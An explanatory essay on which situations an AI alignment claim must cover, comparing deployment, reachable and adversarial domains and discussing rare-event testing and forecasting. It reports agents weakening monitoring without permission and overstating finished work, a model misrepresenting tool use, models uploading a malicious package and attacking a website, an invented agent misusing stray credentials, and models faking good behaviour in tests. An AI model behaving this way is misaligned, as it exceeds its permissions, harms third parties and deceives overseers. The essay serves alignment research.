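# Which Situations an AI Alignment Claim Must Cover

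## What an alignment claim says about situations that have not occurred

AI alignment is the part of artificial intelligence research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. It includes much of what AI companies do to make chatbots and software agents follow instructions, tell the truth and refuse harmful requests. Developers, auditors and critics also use the word for a result, calling a particular model "aligned" or "misaligned". Developers support these judgments in system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities, tests and risks.

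All the evidence for an alignment claim comes from what the model has already done, but the claim is about what it will do next, with new users and perhaps new tools. *What is AI Alignment?*, an explainer from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, says in its definition that the system should do the right thing "even in new situations", but it doesn't specify which ones. A new situation could be a customer's oddly worded request, a folder containing someone else's passwords, a line of gibberish that a researcher spent weeks searching for, or whatever the model meets after its next upgrade. A model can behave well with the customer and badly with the passwords, so "this model is aligned" has no settled meaning until someone specifies which situations count. The set of situations that a claim covers is its domain.

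### A claim about what a system would do

A glass can be fragile without ever having broken. Calling it fragile is a claim about what would happen if it fell, though philosophers still argue over how to analyse such dispositions. Judgements of character are also claims about what someone would do in situations that may not have occurred. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith remarks that he can be quite confident his best friend Bob won't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance.

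Alignment in this sense is dispositional, meaning that it concerns how a system would behave across a domain. The system's record so far is only evidence of that, and the evidence can be weak. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that testers can verify a hypothesis about a model's alignment, under a given way of testing, only if no rival hypothesis predicts the same observable data. An honest model and a model that cheats only in a circumstance the testers never create would produce the same data, so more tests of the same kind will not distinguish them. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) describes a similar pair of systems that behave alike throughout an evaluation and differ only when someone applies a sustained disturbance and then removes it. That paper uses "dispositional alignment" in a more demanding sense, for a system whose internal processes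 stay sensitive to the right values and reasons. The sense used here concerns only how the system would behave, so it requires no theory of those internal processes.

In an influential definition based on motives, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2018 that an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Under this definition, an assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. Better knowledge would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned. Separating bad intent from honest error is useful because a model that misreads a request needs a different remedy from one that sabotages it.

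Christiano's definition of alignment doesn't specify which situations it covers. An assistant may try to do what his employer wants every working day for ten years, then stop trying the first time he finds the safe open. He was aligned for those ten years if the definition covers only his motives given the opportunities he had, but not if it covers every opportunity he might have had. Christiano's wording fits both readings, so people who accept it can still disagree about whether the same assistant, or the same model, is aligned.

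### What should match what

Two papers from 2026 identify problems with the word "alignment" that arise before the question of which situations a claim covers. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, observe that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word should specify what is meant to match which standard. They find three accounts in the research literature. The first requires a system's measurable behaviour to match its developers' intentions. The second requires systems deployed in realistic settings to meet an outside social standard, such as not spreading bias or misinformation. The third, which is how researchers first used the term around 2016, concerns the goals of future systems more capable than people and the danger that such systems would take over. Progress in one sense can be a setback in another. For example,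 a model that makes fewer factual errors does better by the social standard, but a researcher who fears takeover may object that it is also more competent at pursuing whatever goals it actually has.

Jha and colleagues add that "the system does only what we want" and "the system does nothing we don't want" are logically equivalent, but people check them against different sets of cases. To confirm that a model does what its developers want, people score it on a fixed task. To confirm that it does nothing unwanted, they would have to check every way it could go wrong, and nobody can list those. Jha and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, which invented facts at a higher rate than an earlier model, a pattern that can accompany better scores in mathematics. That is progress if the domain is mathematics, but a step backwards if the domain includes questions about real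 people.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, goes further and argues that alignment is not well defined at all. Human intentions and values differ between people, conflict with one another and change over time, partly under the influence of AI systems themselves. He also warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes. Suppose an AI system in the year 2000 had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its conduct would have been unobjectionable given what people knew then. If Transformers later did severe harm, a critic who judges by consequences would have to relabel the system as misaligned decades afterwards. Großmann concludes that people must set the standard in advance. That seems right, and it is easier to do than it sounds, because most of the conduct that worries safety researchers, such as using stolen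 credentials or lying about test results, would break nearly any written standard. He also grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and restricting the conditions is a way of specifying a domain.

### Domain, tolerance and what is held fixed

Once the standard of misconduct is settled, a complete claim has the form "system S, with W held fixed, is aligned over domain D to tolerance t." The claim is true if the system's weighted rate of misconduct over D is at most t.

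The rate of misconduct is a weighted average. Let p(s) be the chance that S misbehaves in situation s, and let w(s) be the weight of s in D, where the weights add up to 1. The rate is the sum of p(s) × w(s) over all situations, and the claim allows it to be at most the tolerance t.

W stands for the parts of the set-up that stay the same while the situations vary: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its tools and its safety filters. W is easy to leave out, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) shows why it matters. The paper treats deployed behaviour as a function of the model, the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory, tools, interface) and the context of use. Suppose two clinics use the same model. In one, it answers a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight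 away. In the other, the software makes it ask for the patient's history, medications and allergies first. The weights are identical, so testing them alone cannot reveal this difference in behaviour. Scaffolding that works well for one model also doesn't necessarily work for another. In a test with 180 transcripts, three leading models and four kinds of scaffolding, a prompt that told the model to help users check its answers raised one model to the top score for doing so and left another's score unchanged.

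Engineers have long made claims that hold only within stated limits. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), on the structured arguments that developers write to show a system is safe enough, calls these "constrained claims". Its example is a system that is safe for authorised employees who use it with text from internal sources. The claim no longer applies if the system is used outside the company. In robotics, the set of conditions for which a developer certifies a machine is called its operational design domain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes a hospital robot that can physically navigate a crowded corridor but is not allowed to enter it at certain hours. If the robot enters during those hours, every guarantee that depended on the domain is void, even if the robot steers well.

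The claim "it never misbehaves, on any input" is the case t = 0 with every input in the domain. If every input has a weight above zero, a single input on which the system might misbehave makes the average greater than zero. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) explicitly adopts this standard as a convention for its proofs, so a system has the alignment property only if its behaviour is right at every input. A language model normally picks each word at random, according to probabilities it assigns. Unless the developer excludes the least likely words, every word has some chance of coming up, and so does every harmful sentence. A usable version of "never" therefore needs a cutoff below which a probability counts as zero.

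### Four candidate domains

People who disagree about whether a model is aligned often have one of four domains in mind.

- **The situations expected in deployment.** These are the situations the system will probably meet in use, each weighted by how often it will occur. The weighted set is the deployment distribution.
- **Every reachable situation.** A situation is reachable if it could actually arise for the system, however rarely. This includes situations that the system brings about by its own actions.
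- **Every possible input.** This adds inputs that use would never produce, among them contrived scenarios, which researchers build to make misconduct tempting or easy, and adversarial inputs, which someone chooses in order to make the system misbehave.
- **The situations that follow a capability gain.** A capability gain is an increase in what the system knows, can work out or can do, whether from further training, new tools or wider access.

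In his essay, Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives the system a real option to successfully act against its overseers. He points out that a system needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every possible one.

Every situation expected in deployment is reachable, and every reachable situation arrives at the system as some input. A system that meets the tolerance t over all inputs therefore also meets it in deployment if t = 0. If t is above zero, it may not, because the rate of misconduct is an average, and a low rate over a large domain can hide a higher rate in a small part of it. Suppose the rate over all inputs is one in a million, and the situations of actual use carry a thousandth of the total weight. If all the misconduct occurs in actual use, the rate there is one in a thousand.

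How an alignment claim weights situations matters as much as which situations it covers, and only the deployment distribution has measurable weights. Weighting reachable situations by frequency would mostly reproduce the deployment claim, because the added rare cases hardly move the average. Someone who cares about reachability therefore has to ask about each situation, or each kind of situation, separately. The set of all possible inputs has no natural weighting. Equal weights would put nearly everything on meaningless strings, while an attacker puts all the weight on the worst input he can find. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) favors the attacker's weighting. Mainstream AI research tries to raise average performance, but the paper argues that alignment research has to bound the worst outcomes, and that the 0.1% of cases a model fails on a benchmark matter more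 than its 99.9% score.

A capability gain does not fit into this nest. New tools or wider access may add reachable situations, but further training can leave every input unchanged and alter what the system does with it. The change is then in S, or in the part of the set-up that W held fixed. For the same reason, Gumbau Mezquita separates the question of whether a fixed system is safe from the question of whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself. He argues that the same theorem about computation rules out a general procedure for answering either question, though it leaves open the possibility of answering them for a particular system. A claim about capability gains therefore covers the present system and its possible successors. The extreme case is the omnipotence test, which concerns what a system would do if nothing could stop it. Successors are also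 harder to test. Carlsmith notes that as a system grows more capable, there are fewer inputs on which anyone can safely try it, because it finds dangerous options in more places. Conversation is a safe test for a weak system but might not be for one that is very good at manipulating people.

### A situation and the input it produces

A situation is a state of the world around the system. An input is the text the model receives from that situation, including anything its tools send back. Different situations can produce the same input. Suppose a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on a user's behalf, opens a file and finds a database password. In a test, the password opens a decoy that researchers have set up. In real use, it opens a company's customer records. If the text is identical, nothing in the input distinguishes the decoy from the real database, so a model with the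 same weights and settings has the same chance of trying the password in either case.

Testers can learn what an agent would do with customer records by reproducing the input it would receive, without putting real records at risk. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it, is also a problem of inputs. If a model behaves well in tests and badly outside them, by more than chance, then something in the inputs must differ between the two.

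In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues apply this idea at OpenAI. They take real conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. The method is less reliable when the input depends on the state of the outside world. For example, a test and a real case may begin with the same input but diverge at the first tool call, because a real server and a simulated one return different text. When the researchers compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with its behavior after release, the largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments, including tools, and much less from changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, their worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead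 of 21.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, also concludes that an evaluation can represent deployment even when the model suspects a test. Many high-stakes tasks look like tests to a model because few people give AI such tasks yet. If the same kinds of task appear in the same proportions in deployment, the model will suspect a test about as often there. The suspicion is then part of how the model responds to that input, whether the input comes from an evaluation or from deployment.

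### An invented coding agent

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a coding agent does 10 million tasks a month. It misbehaves on one ordinary task in 10 million. In one task in 10,000, it comes across credentials it should not have, such as a colleague's password left in a file. It notices that the credentials work in 5% of those tasks, and it misuses them whenever it notices. A certain nonsense string also makes the agent misbehave nine times in ten, but no user sends this string and nothing in the agent's work produces it. The developer later trains a more capable version with the same inclinations, which notices that the credentials work in 80% of such tasks.

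| | Tasks a month | Incidents, present version | Incidents, more capable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 9,999,000 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Tasks with stray credentials | 1,000 | 50 | 800 |
| All tasks | 10,000,000 | about 51 | about 801 |

Over the deployment distribution, the present version misbehaves about five times in a million tasks. Whether that counts as aligned depends on the tolerance. It passes if the tolerance is one incident in 100,000 tasks, which allows 100 a month, but fails if it is one in a million, which allows ten. A trial of 10,000 tasks drawn from real use would reveal little either way, because it has about a 95% chance of showing no incident. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) present a way to predict behaviour at scale from a small trial. They estimate the probability that each test query brings out the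 bad behaviour, then use the way the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many.

The agent is misaligned over reachable situations. It encounters stray credentials in a thousand tasks a month and has a 5% chance of misusing them each time, which is 5,000 times the more generous of the two tolerances. The claim covers each kind of situation separately, so the millions of uneventful tasks do not lower that figure.

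The agent is also misaligned over all possible inputs, where the nonsense string causes a second failure. Suppose the developer trains the agent to leave credentials alone and changes nothing else. The agent is then aligned over reachable situations, as long as the tolerance allows for rare lapses on ordinary tasks, but the string still makes it fail over all possible inputs. If an attacker found the string and a way to deliver it, the string would become part of a reachable situation and the agent would fail there too, even though the agent had not changed.

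After the capability gain, the original agent has 801 incidents, which exceeds even the generous limit of 100 that it met before, although every file and password is the same. The developer could bring the number down to about one by adding a filter that strips credentials from files before the agent reads them. The filter changes W but not the model's weights, so the lower number supports a claim about the agent with the filter, not about the model without it.

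The number of credential incidents each month is the product of three numbers: how often the opportunity arises, how often the agent recognises it, and how often the agent then takes it. Recognition is a matter of capability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls the last number a propensity, meaning a model's tendency to show a particular behaviour. In its experiments on six families of language models, measurements of propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. In the invented case, the propensity is 100% before and after the upgrade. A reader of Christiano's definition could fairly say that the two versions are equally misaligned, since their motives are the same, and that the first version only failed to recognise most of its opportunities.

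## The situations expected in deployment

People usually judge products by how they perform in use. An airline passenger wants to know how often planes crash on real flights, not whether some combination of faults could bring one down. By the same standard, a coding agent is aligned if it almost never misbehaves when customers use it, and a nonsense string that makes it misbehave in a laboratory doesn't matter if no customer sends it.

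### The case for judging a model by its use

Misconduct harms people only where it happens, so its frequency in use is a natural measure of expected harm. The expected number of failures is the number of queries a model will handle multiplied by its failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes this calculation and reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the number of failures their users would see. The result also depends on what the tester counts as a failure, so two published rates may not measure the same thing.

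Anyone with access to records of use can check such a rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports on real coding sessions, so the researchers didn't have to guess which situations would matter. In 1.9% of the sessions, the agent engaged in severe "monitor evasion", weakening monitoring or review processes without the user's permission. In 1.8%, it severely oversold its work, for example by declaring an unfinished task done.

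Testers can also compare two models fairly by running both on the same sample of real use. The coding-session figures don't allow this comparison because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions, so a lower rate might only reflect easier tasks.

Jones and colleagues note that searching for inputs that make a model fail can turn up failures too rare ever to occur in practice, a drawback that sampling doesn't have. A search in the wrong place can also miss failures that do occur.

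### When average behaviour is enough

A system's average behaviour is a sufficient measure only if no single failure matters much. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions in it. In such a situation, what matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. A chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong opening hours is making low-stakes decisions, while an agent that could delete a company's only backup is making a high-stakes one because a single mistake does permanent harm.

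Christiano argues that developers don't have to anticipate tricky situations in a low-stakes setting. If users start sending a new kind of request and the system handles it badly, the developers can add those cases to the training data and retrain. The mistakes made before the system adapts do little harm in total. This holds only if AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

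He states the goal as a bound on how far the system falls short of an aligned one. The total shortfall should be no more than roughly ρk√T, where ρ is the most that one decision can gain or lose, k is the number of decisions made before retraining catches up, and T is the total number of decisions. The bound per decision is then roughly ρk/√T, which shrinks as T grows. If a decision can cost at most $1 and retraining lags by 1,000 decisions, the bound, ignoring a constant factor, is 10 cents per decision after 100 million decisions and one cent after 10 billion. If a single decision can cost $1 billion, with the same lag, the bound after 10 billion decisions is $10 million per decision, which offers no protection.

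Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for a class of simpler problems that excludes neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but offers only an informal argument. He also assumes that developers can score decisions correctly, and says low-stakes settings could still go badly wrong if things deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand. The measured average would then look fine because the people measuring it couldn't recognise the failures.

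His argument is about a system that developers keep retraining, so its weights change. A test before release supports a narrower claim about one fixed set of weights, and it has to find the failures in advance.

### What a clean test rules out

The hypothetical coding agent has about 51 incidents in 10 million tasks, a rate p of 5.1 in a million. Suppose its developer tests it on n tasks drawn at random from real use. Each task passes without incident with probability 1 − p, so if the tasks are independent, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−np), where np is the expected number of incidents in the test.

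With 100,000 test tasks, the developer should expect 0.51 incidents. The probability of seeing none is e^(−0.51), or about 60%, even though the agent will misuse credentials about 50 times in the following month.

By the same formula, an incident rate of 3/n would produce a clean test of n tasks only about 5% of the time, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. After 100,000 clean tasks, the developer can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 3 in 100,000, which is three times the looser of the agent's two tolerances (1 in 100,000).

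A test that allows no incidents needs 300,000 tasks to support that tolerance. The agent does meet the tolerance, but it would complete 300,000 tasks without an incident only about 22% of the time. For the agent to usually pass, the test must include more tasks and allow some incidents. With two million tasks and up to 12 incidents allowed, the agent would pass about three times in four, and an agent right at the tolerance would pass only about 4% of the time.

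### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

Asking a model each question only once can miss a small chance that it will comply with a request it usually refuses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When they always took the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

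The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues builds on this small chance, which they call a query's elicitation probability. It has four steps:

1. Draw a test set of, say, 1,000 queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each one.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. About one query in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, two in 1,000 as high as the next, and so on. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
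4. Extend the line to the scale of the release. For n queries, solve log(1/n) = aψ + b for ψ, then turn the score back into a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the worst query among n.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tails of very different distributions take one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is nearly straight when plotted this way.

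The forecast can climb quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, and the straight-line forecast shrinks it by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have about a 0.2% chance of eliciting the behaviour, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test that asked 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly not have elicited it.

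The probability of at least one failure across n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula with a separate p for each query. This probability can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, and forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Some very large misses, mostly on tiny probabilities, raised the average, but 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with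 72% for the simpler method, which matters because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

To test ordinary use, the researchers also wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 when no prompt in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful. A multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools, as the researchers acknowledge.

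The line depends on only the ten highest scores, so an unlucky test set can give it the wrong slope. The experiments also extended the line to at most about a thousand times the size of the test. The coding agent's developer would be extending it from thousands of tasks to 10 million a month, and could not check the result before release.

The method also needs good estimates of very small probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses replies that give the same instructions in different words. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, each appearance counts as a thousandth of one. This took 10 to 20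 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights and an automatic judge that recognises harmful replies. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered. They start many replies and repeatedly shift sampling towards the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the failure.

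Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to provoke harmful answers. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer was less than one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%. A test set can therefore cover every topic users will raise and still misjudge the risk if it omits the ways they will phrase their questions.

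### Replaying real usage before release

Developers can get realistic phrasing from their own logs. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who replay real conversations through an unreleased model, analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts of the rates of 20 kinds of misconduct before looking at the outcomes. They compared the replays with OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts in seven. This is good evidence that a representative sample is better for comparing two models than a set of deliberately hard prompts.

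The replays did less well against a forecast that assumes a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. They were closer to the truth in only 11 of 20 categories, and their average score was slightly worse. However, they were closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed a lot. The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but presents the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, so misses this large were unusual.

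Sample size limits what replays can find. With about 700,000 replies, Williams and colleagues could expect to catch a new kind of misconduct only if it occurred more than 2.86 times in 100,000. They assumed their audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times. A type that occurs 2.86 times in 100,000 should appear 20 times in the sample, which leaves a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten appearances. Across ten such types, the chance that at least one appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. For misconduct in general, OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one in 200,000 messages, which is almost exactly the invented coding agent's rate.

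The conversations also cover only part of deployment. They come from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and they leave out business accounts, other companies' software built on the models, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In a separate experiment, the researchers replayed about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees, with another model simulating the replies from tools. A third model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. But employees at an AI company probably use a coding agent differently from most customers, and the experiment didn't measure how differently.

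### Usage that changes after release

Adam Kalai, a safety researcher at OpenAI, has proposed testing training methods across many simulated worlds. In *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, Kalai (2025) says that any guarantee from sampling covers only future cases drawn from the same distribution, and that if the simulation misrepresents the real world, "you don't get any guarantees at all."

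How much this matters depends on how fast usage changes. Between OpenAI's releases, changes in what users asked caused modest forecasting errors. Misconduct rates in a typical category also often varied more within one model's period of use than between one model and the next. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. A much smaller change would push the coding agent past the generous tolerance. If customers began using it on older, messier projects and stray credentials turned up in one task in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, its incidents would rise from about 51 a month to about 501, with no change to its weights.

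A defender of the deployment standard can answer, as Christiano does, that developers should keep measuring after release and retrain when the rate rises. This works as long as the extra 450 incidents do little harm. If one of them exposes a hospital's patient records, retraining comes too late to protect those patients.

The model's behaviour also affects how people use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview system card* describes a model so reliable in testing and early internal use that staff came to use it quite broadly, often with wider access and less frequent human interaction than earlier models had. Its reliability therefore led staff to use it for work in which a failure does more damage. It rarely failed, but when it did, it sometimes took actions that Anthropic found "quite concerning".

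This weakens the deployment standard's appeal as a way to compare models. Suppose a new agent misuses credentials half as often as the old one when it finds them, and its users are so impressed that they give it four times as many tasks where credentials turn up. It will cause twice as many incidents. A test that runs both agents on the old agent's tasks would show the new one causing half as many. Both results are correct, but they apply to different deployment distributions, and the developer can observe only the old agent's distribution before release.

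### Hostile users

Some users will try to make a model misbehave, so an estimate of its misbehavior rate in deployment has to include them. The estimate then depends on how much weight they get. OpenAI's sample of conversations probably includes some hostile users, but anyone planning serious misuse has good reason to opt out of data collection or use a service the sample excludes.

An attacker can also send the same query many times. If a query has a one-in-10,000 chance of working and he sends it 10,000 times, he has a 63% chance of at least one success. In a forecast based on ordinary use, that query would look nearly harmless. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, but they acknowledge that real attackers break this assumption by adjusting their queries to the model's responses.

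An attacker's input becomes more common if the model handles it badly, unlike an ordinary user's question. Once someone finds an input that works, he will use it again and may share it, so an input that was almost absent from last month's records can be common next month. Past frequency is therefore a poor guide to what attackers will send, even when an alignment claim covers only real use.

### Rare disasters and weighting by harm

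A low average failure rate can hide rare, disastrous failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) argues that this matters most for agents, because a single rare run can delete a production database or make an irreversible payment. If a billion people ran agents, even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per run would produce many failures.

An average might barely reflect serious incidents like those Anthropic recently found. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company found four cases in which its models reached the open internet during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website. Four cases in 481 million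 transcripts is less than one in 100 million. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." Because the incidents happened during testing, a count of customers' sessions would also leave them out.

A defender of the deployment standard can reply that people should weight outcomes by harm. In the formula for the rate of misconduct, they would multiply each term p(s) × w(s) by h(s), the harm that misconduct would do in situation s. The sum is then the expected harm per task.

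For the coding agent, suppose an ordinary incident costs $100 and a misused credential costs $10,000. The monthly total is about $500,000, nearly all of it from misused credentials. Suppose the agent also has a one-in-a-billion chance per task of wiping a customer's records along with every backup, at a cost of $1 billion. This adds 0.01 incidents a month, raising the incident count by about 0.02%. But it adds $10 million a month to the expected harm, 20 times everything else combined, so weighting by harm catches the disaster that the average missed.

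But the result now depends on the chance of the disaster, which the developer can't measure. If the chance is one in 100 billion, the disaster adds only $100,000 a month and the credentials are the bigger problem. Ruling out a one-in-a-billion rate by sampling takes about three billion tasks without a disaster, or 25 years of the agent's use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The developer could use a forecasting method instead, but its assumptions are hardest to check for events this rare.

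Someone also has to decide how bad each outcome is. Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes judging a system by the whole range of outcomes it might produce. A system would have to keep its probability of breaking a rule below one threshold and its average loss in the worst cases, say the worst 1%, below another. Evaluators would compare average results only among systems that pass both. Duffey concedes that trading false alarms against catastrophes is an "inherently value-laden decision". Two companies could agree on every measurement of the same agent and still disagree about whether it is aligned, because one considers a leaked medical record worse than the other does. The worst-cases threshold also has the sampling problem, since a one-in-a-billion event will almost certainly not occur in 100,000 simulated runs and so won't be counted in the worst 1%.

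Under the deployment standard, anyone with the records could count incidents and get the same answer. Weighting by harm also gives up part of that advantage, because people can disagree about how harmful an outcome is. The larger the harm a person assigns to an outcome, the less its frequency affects the verdict. Someone who thinks an AI system could permanently take control from people may set that harm so high that no rate a developer could demonstrate would be low enough. That person would not accept rarity as a reason to leave the situation out.

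## Every situation the system could reach

If rarity doesn't excuse a disaster, we can judge each kind of situation separately instead of averaging across them. On this view, a system is aligned if its rate of misconduct stays within the tolerance in every kind of situation it could encounter, however unlikely. Its conduct in situations that could never arise doesn't matter. By this standard, the invented coding agent fails because of its misconduct with stray credentials, whatever its overall average. Its response to the nonsense string doesn't count against it, because nobody will send that string.

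Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, defends a similar view. He argues, against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that a system with strange, inhuman motives could still be safe. He compares it to an image classifier, which some altered pictures can fool even though they wouldn't fool a person. The classifier can still be reliable enough for real use, even on photographs unlike its training data.

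Carlsmith wants a system that follows instructions without going rogue, for example by committing sabotage, resisting shutdown or taking power from people. Such a system can react oddly to odd inputs, as long as it doesn't go rogue when it gets a real chance to. A system trusted to run the world on its own judgement would have to meet a much higher standard, because it would pursue its values so hard that a small flaw in them could ruin the outcome.

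### Safe and dangerous inputs

Carlsmith uses "input" to mean the whole environment in which a system could take some option, not only the text it receives. In this sense, a real password and a decoy with identical text are different inputs.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives the system a real option to go rogue. In a September 2025 talk, Carlsmith used the word only for inputs where one choice would give the system a non-trivial chance of disempowering all of humanity. If a coding agent finds a working password to a customer database, that input is dangerous only in the broader sense.

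All other inputs are safe in the sense that if the system misbehaves, people can still retrain it and try again, though the misbehavior may cause harm. An input can be safe because the system is too weak to exploit it, or because a strong system has few options there, such as when it is still in training or confined to a test environment.

The first mistake on a dangerous input, in the stricter sense, could leave nobody able to correct it. Christiano's argument for judging a system by its average relies on retraining after failures, so it doesn't apply here. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to secure good behaviour on dangerous inputs using only evidence from safe ones. They have to do this again for each later system, although each success is some evidence that their methods work.

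First attempts can succeed, as in Carlsmith's example of the Moon landing, which worked the first time because engineers had already tested enough close analogues. Those engineers didn't have to worry about being deceived, but a capable AI system that wanted access to dangerous inputs could behave well in every test in order to get it. Carlsmith adds that developers may misjudge the system's work, or recognise good behaviour but fail to train it. Some situations they would like to test don't exist yet, and they may not understand how the system reaches its decisions.

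He also recommends that developers raise a system's capability while its options are still few, test the stronger system thoroughly, and only then give it more options. If they do both at once, the system gets its first dangerous options before anyone knows how it behaves.

### Carlsmith's four steps

In the talk, Carlsmith divides the problem into four steps:

1. Get the system to follow instructions on the safe inputs that developers can test. The main obstacle is judging its work accurately once it does things that people can't easily check. If graders reward cheating because they fail to notice it, the system learns to cheat.
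2. Make sure the system isn't faking, that is, behaving well in tests to mislead people about what it would do elsewhere. Researchers can study the ingredients of such deception separately, deliberately build models that deceive, or catch deception in ordinary models and examine it.
3. Learn enough about how behaviour carries over from safe inputs to dangerous ones to rule out the other ways it could break down.
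4. Give the system instructions that forbid rogue behaviour.

Carlsmith expects the second step to be the hardest, since a skilled faker gives the same test results as an honest system. He thinks the fourth should be the easiest, because sabotage or an attempted takeover would violate almost any sensible instructions. The first leaves some room for error because a system that learns to cheat on tasks won't necessarily try to seize power, though he admits that nobody knows how far such habits spread. He offers the steps as a way to divide up the problem and says he isn't sure they count as a plan.

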